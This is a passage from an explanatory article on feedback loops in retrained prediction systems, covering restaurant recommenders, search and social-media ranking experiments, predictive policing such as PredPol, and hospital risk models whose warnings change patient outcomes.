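|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own most frequent venues | 0.322 | 0.353 | 15.1% | 45.8% |
| Venues similar to those the person visits | 0.308 | 0.283 | 5.1% | 21.0% |
| Venues that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 19.3% | 61.8% |
| Wherever people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 12.0% | 47.1% |

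Across all four areas, 21–71% of venues ended up with no visits from the simulated residents when the recommender was retrained, compared with 5–30% when it trained only once. Retraining accounts for 67% of the loss in the first row (30.7 of 45.8 percentage points), and for between 55% and 75% for every algorithm in every area. A venue that gets no visits for four months disappears from the training data, so the recommender stops suggesting it. Venues in quiet neighbourhoods were the most likely to lose all their visits, and the loss was slightly greater in poorer neighbourhoods.

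The algorithm that recommends people's own favourites was the most accurate in every area, but it left people 15–21% more segregated than they really were. In Boston, the segregation score of the lowest income group, already the most segregated, rose from 0.360 to 0.413. The two algorithms that rely most on other people's visits reduced segregation by sending people to the same places. People's visits overlapped 4.4 to 6.2 times as much as in reality, and the algorithm based on similar people left the most venues unvisited.

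Travel distance does not explain the segregation. When Boston residents picked at random among venues within reach, segregation was only 0.163 and just 3% of venues went unvisited.

The number of lost venues depends heavily on the assumption that residents follow a recommendation on every food trip. Nobody in the simulation walks into a place they noticed from the street, so a venue that drops out of the recommendations cannot recover. When Weng and colleagues let residents in Boston keep to their real visits on some trips, fewer venues went unvisited. An "unvisited" venue might also have plenty of other customers, because the count covers only the few thousand residents in the simulation. The finding about segregation is more robust, because the algorithms ranked in the same order at every adoption rate tested, from 25% to 100%.

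Other algorithms might do less damage. LightGCN, tested only in Boston, left 17.8% of venues unvisited, fewer than any of the four main algorithms. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, the same algorithm directed everyone to the same 20 items. Limits on distance and capacity probably explain some of the difference, since 20 restaurants could not serve all of Boston. An algorithm's effect in one market is therefore a poor guide to its effect in another.

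### Promoting less popular venues

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy called tail-boost, which re-ranks the recommendations of a platform's existing algorithm. It gives each venue a new score:

new score = (1 − λ) × algorithm's score + λ × bonus

The bonus is 1 / log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the last four months, so less popular venues get a larger bonus. The method rescales the algorithm's score and the bonus to run from 0 to 1 each before combining them. The platform chooses λ, the strength of the adjustment.

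Suppose a popular restaurant has a score of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.1, while a little-known one has a score of 0.5 and a bonus of 0.8. With λ = 0.4, their new scores are 0.58 and 0.62, so the little-known restaurant moves ahead. Any visits it gains as a result help keep it in the data for the next retraining.

In Boston, the researchers used the strongest adjustment tested that lowered each algorithm's accuracy on past visits by no more than 15%. This reduced the number of unvisited venues by 54–75%. Segregation fell by 4–14% with three of the algorithms and rose by 1% with the fourth. With the most accurate algorithm, segregation went from 21% above its real level to 13% above. Each algorithm was simulated only once, so small differences between these figures may be due to chance.

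The researchers checked whether the algorithms reduced segregation by sending people to places where they felt out of place. They measured the share of venues each person visited where that person's own income group accounted for at least half of the time spent by other visitors. This share fell with only one algorithm, by 7.9%, and rose with the others.

A personalised alternative, which matched each person's recommendations to the share of less popular venues in their own history, had a much smaller effect. With the two algorithms tested, the change in the number of unvisited venues ranged from an 8.7% reduction to a 0.9% increase. Most people had rarely visited less popular venues, so their recommendations contained few of them.

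### Why accuracy on past data misses these effects

Platforms usually choose an algorithm by training it on old records and checking how well it predicts what people did next. The recommendations cannot influence anyone in this test, so they cannot draw customers away from a restaurant or make people more alike. In the terms of the retraining theory, the test measures a model's error on data that the model did not produce.

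The test also gives high scores to algorithms that recommend people's favourite restaurants, because people often return to them. Once people follow those recommendations, though, the algorithm keeps them from going elsewhere. Tail-boost scores worse because it moves down the places that people visited. In all four areas, switching from the most accurate algorithm to the second most accurate would have reduced both segregation and the number of unvisited venues, while lowering accuracy by only 4–5%. A platform that looked only at accuracy would reject both Tail-boost and this switch.

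High accuracy is not always a bad sign. In the 2025 Amazon simulation, the most accurate algorithm also best preserved the differences between customers. A platform therefore cannot tell from an accuracy score whether an algorithm will do harm.

The old records used in the test may reflect the influence of an earlier recommender. Chaney and colleagues point out that the test then favours algorithms that resemble the earlier one. For example, researchers often compare algorithms using data from MovieLens, a site that recommends films by finding patterns in many users' past behaviour. Algorithms that work the same way will probably do well on its data, whether or not they best reflect what people like.

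Testing accuracy after deployment does not solve the problem either, because by then the recommender has influenced the visits it is supposed to predict. Weng and colleagues consider measuring accuracy inside the loop an open problem.

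## What have experiments on real platforms shown?

Simulations show what a recommender would do to people who respond in an assumed way. To find out how people actually respond, researchers randomly assign users to different versions of a feed or search results page, then compare the groups. These experiments have found that ranking strongly affects what people click on. Its effects on what people think are much smaller and depend on what the researchers change.

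### How far a search engine can move clicks

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write performative power, the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data, as a formula:

P = maximum over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here u is a user and f is an action the platform could take, such as changing its ranking. The user's data are currently z(u) and would be z_f(u) if the platform took that action. "Dist" is a measure of difference chosen to suit the question, and E averages over chance. An investigator who cares about clicks on one search result could set Dist to 1 if the action changes whether the user clicks on it, and to 0 otherwise.

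Nobody can test every action a platform might take, but P is a maximum over those actions, so the effect of any one of them gives a lower limit on P. For example, *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advert got 0.0048 more clicks per display in the first slot than in the second. The search engine's performative power over those clicks is therefore at least 0.0048. Adverts in the second slot got 0.023 clicks per display, so the first slot brought 21% more clicks.

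In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this power with an experiment modelled on the Google Shopping case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google had moved rival price-comparison services down its search results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The European Union's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

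The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension, which collected data from September 2023 to January 2024. For each search, the extension picked an arrangement of the results at random and applied it before the participant saw the page. On Google, the top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place but 24% when swapped with the second result, a relative drop of 44%. When it was swapped with the third result, its clicks fell by 63%. On Bing, swapping the top two results reduced the first one's clicks by 53%, but this figure is less certain because only about 500 of the 45,625 clicks came from Bing.

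The 66% figure quoted earlier combines the effects of several changes. It compares a page where the result comes first, without adverts or shopping boxes above or beside it, to a page that has these features and puts the result second. It also covers only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, which make up about 3% of the data.

In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks. A search engine that retrained on raw clicks would therefore find support for almost any order it had chosen, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe the rankings they tested as close to performatively stable. Google's usual order still reflected some real differences in relevance. The result Google normally ranked first got more clicks at the top of the page than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there.

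To estimate a platform's power over a whole business, an investigator also needs to know how much of the business's traffic passes through the platform. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is among the top two results. They take 66% as the loss at the top position and reduce it by a fifth to allow for the second:

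0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

Google could then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. If Google moved the site down one place without adding adverts or boxes, the loss would be 44%, and the same calculation would give about 20%.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

People can change what they click on without changing their opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether ranking can also change political opinions.

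In 2023, X let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered these posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. Researchers recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov, assigned each person to a feed at random, and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

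Before the experiment, 1,206 of these people had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. Within each group, they compared people who switched feeds with people who kept the one they had.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on, in points (95% interval) | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
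|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | 9.8% | 10.0% |
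| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Small mismatches in the table come from rounding. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. The 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, so the rise in Republican priorities could be anywhere from under one point to almost nine. Every effect of switching the algorithm on is statistically significant, though several only narrowly, and none of the differences between the last two columns is significant.

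With so many questions, a few might show an effect by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) Switching the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 in the same direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This second comparison had three times as many people, enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12, so a small sample does not explain the null result.

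Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. On a measure that combined the two, the estimated effects were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off. A summary from the University of St. Gallen, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), suggests opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to change.

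The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test such differences reliably. The results also come from one platform in one summer, and X may have changed its algorithm during the experiment or since.

### How influence can outlast the algorithm

Several hundred participants let the researchers record the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

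People who switched the algorithm on also started to follow more conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in their chronological feed too, so the researchers compared what participants would have seen in their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had kept the chronological feed, an increase of 60%, though the interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points). Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to this share.

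Suppose the algorithm moves someone's opinions by an amount r while it is on, and by a further amount k through the accounts they start to follow because of it. Switching it on moves their opinions by r + k. Switching it off later removes only r, because they still follow those accounts. If r is small, an experiment that only switches the algorithm off will show almost no effect, even if k is large.

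The levels in the table fit this explanation. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people who had started with the chronological feed had levels close to those of people who had used the algorithm all along. For example, 40.9% of the first group and 41.0% of the second had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president.

But the researchers did not assign people's original feeds at random. People who used the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often university-educated. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Newly followed accounts may explain only part of the lasting influence. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, less than the changes in opinion, although people who already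 followed some may have followed more.

If the explanation is right, earlier models still have influence through the accounts people follow on X, an effect that the basic theory of retraining leaves out.

### Removing content on Facebook, adding it on YouTube

During the 2020 US election, academics and staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran several large experiments that reduced or removed a feature of the feed. In one, they replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content that people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Another experiment reduced reshared content and did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

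A third experiment tested whether people become polarised because they mostly see posts from their own side. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for three months. Among 23,377 participants, the share of content from these sources was 53.7% in the control group and 36.2% in the treated group. Some of the replacement content came from the other side, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

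The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. One possible reason is that people saw little political content. For the typical American user, Facebook classified only about 7% of content as political.

These null results match what happened when people on X switched the algorithm off, and they have the same limitation. Many participants had already used Facebook for years by 2020, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure the effects of that earlier use. But they found no sign that the experiment changed newer users more than long-standing ones, as it might have if lasting influence from earlier use had hidden an effect.

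A chronological feed also differs from the feed people would have had if ranking had never existed. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, the pool of available posts developed under a system that ranks them. For example, someone may have joined dozens of busy groups because the algorithm hid most of the groups' posts. Switching off the algorithm changes the order of those posts, but the person still belongs to the same groups.

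Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, took the opposite approach and made recommendations more partisan. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos so that they could control its recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they tried to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics of YouTube describe. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

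Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), also warned that academic experiments can detect effects only above a certain size. The result is good evidence against large changes from a single sitting, but much weaker evidence about months of viewing, when changes too small to detect in one session might add up.

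### Changing how hostile the feed is

Experiments that targeted the content of posts, instead of their source or order, did affect polarisation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to re-rank X feeds during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

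The experiment lasted ten days, with re-ranking in the last seven. In one half, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91% compared with a control group. In the other half, it added hostile posts from the participants' own political side, which increased exposure by 23%. At the end, 1,256 people rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

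Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 points warmer towards the other party (interval 0.15 to 4.06). Seeing more made them 2.48 points colder (interval 0.17 to 4.79). People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in short surveys within the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The changes in feelings towards the other party may also fade. The researchers measured them only once after the experiment, on the following day.

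Facebook users in the like-minded sources experiment may have shown no such change because it barely reduced the hostility in their feeds. Moving like-minded sources down the feed reduced the share of uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Too small a sample is a less likely reason, because Nyhan and colleagues estimated that theirs was large enough to detect a change of 0.019 standard deviations in affective polarisation.

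A larger and longer experiment found a similar but smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. Some moved constructive posts up the feed or added posts that both parties' supporters might value. One also moved insulting and outraged posts down, and another added news from a balanced set of reliable outlets.

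Across all 9,386 participants, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Only two rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own, one that added news and one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three, so the small effect on polarisation needs confirmation. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so a platform might be able to produce a larger effect.

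People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. If X had already found the ranking that kept people on the site longest, a change made for another purpose should not have increased their time there. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can sometimes reduce polarisation without losing engagement. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, especially when the ranking added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

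### Why these experiments miss most of the loop

These experiments mostly test how a ranking changes people's behaviour, not what happens after the platform retrains its model on that behaviour. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in 2020, so the participants in the like-minded sources experiment made up about one in 10,000 of them. Even if Facebook retrained its ranking model on everyone's data, the participants' altered behaviour could hardly have affected the model. Any effect would have reached the treated and control groups alike, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

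In that experiment, people who saw fewer like-minded posts became more likely to comment on or reshare each one they did see. A model retrained on these reactions might have moved such posts back up the feed. The researchers kept the demotion in place throughout, so they measured the effect of seeing less of this content but not how retraining would have changed the feed.

The search experiment excludes the loop by design. To combine data from tens of thousands of searches, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that rearranging one page of results did not affect what people did in later searches. They kept the changes small partly to make this assumption reasonable.

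Part of the loop did operate on X. Participants used the live algorithm for seven weeks, and the accounts they started to follow then influenced what their feeds showed. But this happened to everyone with the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could not separate the effect of this feedback from the effect of the algorithm's initial choices.

Changing the rankings for everyone could also have different effects from changing them for a few thousand volunteers. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, because people who are less polarised share less polarising content and creators would adapt what they post. They could not test this in their experiment, since the participants' friends and the people they followed still used the ordinary feeds.

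To measure the effect of retraining itself, a platform would need to divide its users into communities that have little contact and give each its own copy of the ranking model. It could then retrain some copies on their own community's data, leave the others unchanged, and compare what happened to the users. Weng and colleagues could do this for restaurant visits because they simulated the whole city. On a social network, only the platform could run such an experiment, and people in different communities would still influence one another somewhat.

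## How do predictions mislead police and doctors who act on them?

Police know only about the crimes that officers come across or that people report. If a program is trained on those records and also decides where officers go, it influences which crimes appear in its future data. Hospitals usually know whether a patient survived, but the prediction may have changed the treatment, and the treatment may have changed the outcome.

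### Police find crime where they look

Suppose areas A and B each have 10 crimes a day, and officers detect a share of each area's crimes equal to its share of patrols. Based on past records, the police send 60% of patrols to A and 40% to B, so they record 6 crimes in A and 4 in B. A program that treats these records as a measure of crime will estimate that A has 60% of the crime and send 60% of patrols there again, so the error never corrects itself. A starting split of 80 to 20 would also reproduce itself, so every split is what the retraining theory calls performatively stable.

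If the police instead send all patrols to A, the top-ranked area, they record 10 crimes there and none in B. B now looks free of crime, and later patrol records won't reveal the mistake because nobody patrols B.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this problem in PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used to plan patrols. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. For each small area, it predicts the rate of incidents at time t as

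rate(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the area's background rate, and the sum adds a boost for each earlier incident, at time tᵢ. The boost starts at θω and then fades, faster when ω is larger. The formula doesn't use residents' race or income. But a recorded incident raises the forecast by the same amount whether it was recorded because crime rose or because more officers were looking for it.

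### The Oakland simulation

For *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac ran a public version of PredPol's algorithm on police records from Oakland, California, using data from 2010 to predict crime in 2011. The algorithm recommended sending officers to neighbourhoods with mostly black residents, where police were already going, according to the news site Mic's article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*.

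To judge these recommendations, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police, so they used public health data to simulate a population of likely drug users. According to Ensign and colleagues, once the program learned from the additional drug crime that simulated police found where they patrolled, its predictions moved far from the estimated crime rates and it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

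The figures that Ensign and colleagues took from this work show how selective the original records may have been. The district with the most recorded incidents had 609 and an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day, while another, chosen at random, had 7 and an estimated 2.36 a day. The first district had 87 times as many records but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. Some of this gap could have other causes, since drug use at home is harder for police to find than dealing on a street corner.

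Critics have described the Oakland records as drug arrests, whereas PredPol learned from crime reports. Lum and Isaac reply in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that they used the police department's crime reports. The distinction may not matter much for drug offences. Drug use rarely has a victim who calls the police, so many of the reports probably depend on where officers go.

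### How a small difference can take over

Ensign and colleagues explained the loop with an urn that holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The number of balls of each colour represents the crimes on record. Each day works as follows:

1. The police draw a ball at random, send an officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour.

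When both areas have the same crime rate, the police never learn this, because the share of red balls eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the share of red will most likely settle between 50% and 70%. If it starts with one of each, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Unequal crime rates lead to a more extreme result. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. Ensign and colleagues proved that all patrols will eventually go to B. If B gets a share s of the patrols, its expected share of newly recorded crimes is

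0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

This is larger than s unless s is 0 or 1. From an even split, B supplies 52.4% of the new records. Those records raise B's share of patrols, which raises its share of the next records, and so on.

The shift can be very slow, though. If each area starts with 100 records and an officer makes one visit a day, by the same formula B would take more than 350 years to reach even 60% of patrols. It speeds up with more visits, a larger difference in crime rates, or a program that discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two busiest Oakland districts over 1,000 days, with each record having a 1% chance of being discarded every day. The simulation converged on sending every patrol to the busier district, although the estimated crime rates justified only 56.7%.

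### Crimes that victims report

Police also learn about crimes from the public, and someone whose car is stolen will usually report it whether or not an officer was nearby. Ensign and colleagues added such reports to the urn model. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, their formula gives area B 53.6% of patrols in the long run instead of 100%. The correct share is 52.4%. For the two Oakland districts, the formula gives the busier one about 60%, while the correct share is 56.7%.

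In these examples, reports from the public remove most of the distortion. Ensign and colleagues emphasize the remaining distortion more. Their simulations of PredPol itself give some reason for this, because the program still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported crimes.

They proposed correcting the records for how often police patrol each area. In the original example, the police could divide the crimes they found by the share of patrols:

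A: 6 / 0.6 = 10

B: 4 / 0.4 = 10

The corrected figures are equal for the two areas. Ensign and colleagues get the same effect by discarding some records at random. The police keep each crime found in A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and each crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. On average, they keep 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 crimes from A and 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 from B, so A no longer appears to have more crime. One practical advantage is that a police force can filter the data without changing the prediction program.

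Ensign and colleagues tested the filter by simulating a year of patrols 300 times. PredPol's unfiltered forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the correct shares. The filtered forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct shares.

The correction needs at least a few patrols everywhere. If every officer goes to A, there are no records from B to adjust. It also works only if officers who visit an area find crime there at its true rate. If officers record minor offences in one neighbourhood and ignore them in another, adjusting for the number of patrols will not remove the bias. Reports from the public have gaps too, because people in some areas report crimes less often than people in others.

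### A field experiment in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, looked for bias in a field experiment that three Los Angeles police divisions ran between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, which they could patrol when they had time. An algorithm of the same kind as PredPol's picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the other days. Officers did not know which map they had. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm learned from reported crimes, not arrests.

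The shares of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on algorithm days.

Inside the boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm being better at finding places with a lot of crime. As evidence, they compare the number of arrests per 100 recorded crimes:

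| Division | Boxes chosen by analyst | Boxes chosen by algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The difference is statistically significant only in Foothill, where the algorithm's boxes had fewer arrests per crime. This would be less reassuring if officers recorded more crimes because they were in the boxes, since that would lower arrests per crime even if they treated people the same way.

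The experiment is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not quickly make arrests more biased, but it does not show that the arrests were fair. The analysts worked from information about the same city and may have had the same blind spots as the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot detect a bias common to both. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, and arrests make up 1.6% of the department's recorded contacts with the public.

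The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions and used the same crime records, so if patrols distorted those records over months, the distortion would have affected both. The American Mathematical Society notes that PredPol grew out of research by Brantingham and others at the University of California, Los Angeles.

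Differences in the data help reconcile the Oakland and Los Angeles results. The Oakland simulation fed a program drug crimes that police had found, while the Los Angeles algorithm learned about property crimes from reports. If the Los Angeles algorithm had learned from arrests, the doubling of arrests in its boxes would have raised its forecasts for those places. Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that "pessimism may be warranted" about models that use arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

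### When treatment hides the risk

Reports from victims can bias a program's predictions in the opposite direction. If patrols prevent burglaries in an area, victims there report fewer of them, and the area looks safer than it would be without the patrols. Similarly, patients whom doctors treat successfully look less at risk than they would be without treatment.

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save 20 of the 40, so 20 die. After engineers retrain the model on these outcomes, it predicts a 20% risk of death for such patients. If the hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, doctors will now withhold the treatment that lowered the risk. In the next group of 100, 40 patients die, and retraining brings the prediction back to 40%. The hospital then alternates between treating and not treating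 such patients, and each untreated group has 20 deaths that treatment would have prevented.

The 20% figure accurately estimates the risk for treated patients. To decide whether to treat someone, doctors also need to know the risk without treatment, but the new records no longer include any untreated patients. Even before a model is retrained, its warnings can start to look like false alarms. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. If the hospital then compares the warnings with what happened, the model seems to exaggerate the danger, and staff may stop using it even though its warnings led to effective treatment.

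Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate how a patient would fare under each possible treatment. In the example, such a model would give a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and retraining would keep the two separate. Ideally, engineers would build it with data from randomised trials. If they use ordinary hospital records, they must assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. That assumption is doubtful when doctors base decisions partly on how ill a patient looks.

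### A simulation of successive hospital models

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated how quickly these effects could damage a model, using the records of 130,000 intensive care patients from hospitals in New York and Boston. In the simulation, doctors acted on some of a model's correct warnings. When this prevented a death, the researchers changed the patient's recorded outcome from death to survival.

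Each time the researchers trained a mortality model, they set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths. They then measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. Lower specificity means more false alarms.

In the first scenario, researchers divided the records into ten periods and retrained a mortality model after each. Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining raised false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors (specificity fell from 44% to 27%). The model's performance fell for one or two rounds of retraining and then roughly levelled off.

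In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to death. Engineers then trained a new model to predict deaths, using the records from that period. Without the first model, those records would have contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within three days of a kidney injury. If half of the first model's correct warnings worked, they prevented 185 of these deaths. The new model then had a specificity of 54%, compared with 63% without the first model, because it had learned from patients who arrived dangerously ill and survived, with no information about why they survived.

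In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once. When doctors acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed, and the researchers counted the other model's prediction as out of date and therefore invalid. When doctors acted on three-quarters of warnings, about 25% of the kidney injury predictions and 30% of the death predictions became invalid. The share of predictions that were both valid and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. When doctors acted on only a tenth of warnings, the effect was negligible. This measure is harsh because it counts an out-of-date prediction as a failure even if it would still have come true.

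The team published a final version in a medical journal in 2023. In that version, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), specificity fell by 9–39% of its original value in the first scenario and by 8–15% in the second. In the third, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

Another assumption may partly explain why preventing 5% of the deaths a model correctly predicts does such surprisingly large damage. Vaid and colleagues assumed that doctors would neglect some patients the model called low-risk, and that 1% of the patients it correctly called low-risk would die as a result. Such deaths are very hard to predict from a patient's records, so a model that must catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people. But Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harms a model even with little or no neglect.

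The data used to evaluate the retrained models still included outcomes that doctors had changed by acting on predictions. A patient whom the model correctly flagged and doctors saved could therefore count as a false alarm. Some of the measured loss in performance may come from cases where the model helped save lives.

Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies. One gave the model an input showing whether doctors had acted on a prediction for that patient. The other removed patients from the training data if doctors had acted on a prediction for them. Neither fully restored performance, and both require hospitals to record when a prediction changed a patient's care.

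Retraining can also make a model more accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six years of records, retraining it every six months raised its average accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9%. Retraining helps when patients or hospital practices have changed for reasons unrelated to the model, as they did during the pandemic. It can be harmful when the model's own use has changed the outcomes, and engineers often have to deal with both kinds of change at once.

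### When withholding treatment makes a forecast come true

When a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors may reserve it for the patients most likely to survive rather than those with the worst forecasts. A pessimistic forecast can then cause the death it predicts, because the patient goes without the treatment.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO. They die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for later patients with the same condition. If ECMO improves enough to save some of those later patients, the hospital will not find out, because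 none of them receives it.

When doctors withhold treatment because they expect a patient to die, even a correct forecast can fulfil itself. Some patients would have died with the treatment too, only later or from another cause. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" when it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about, and "transformative" when it changes the outcome itself. Both leave the same record of a patient who had a poor forecast and died, so doctors cannot learn from these records how often the forecast was wrong.

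Patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast might be more informative. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests identifying them in large datasets and giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. But these patients' outcomes could give too optimistic a picture of how others would fare with treatment, because a doctor who ignores a poor forecast may have noticed a good sign that is missing from the records.

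### Why accuracy can rise while patients do worse

Hospitals often judge a model by rechecking its accuracy once it is in use. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can pass this check while harming patients.

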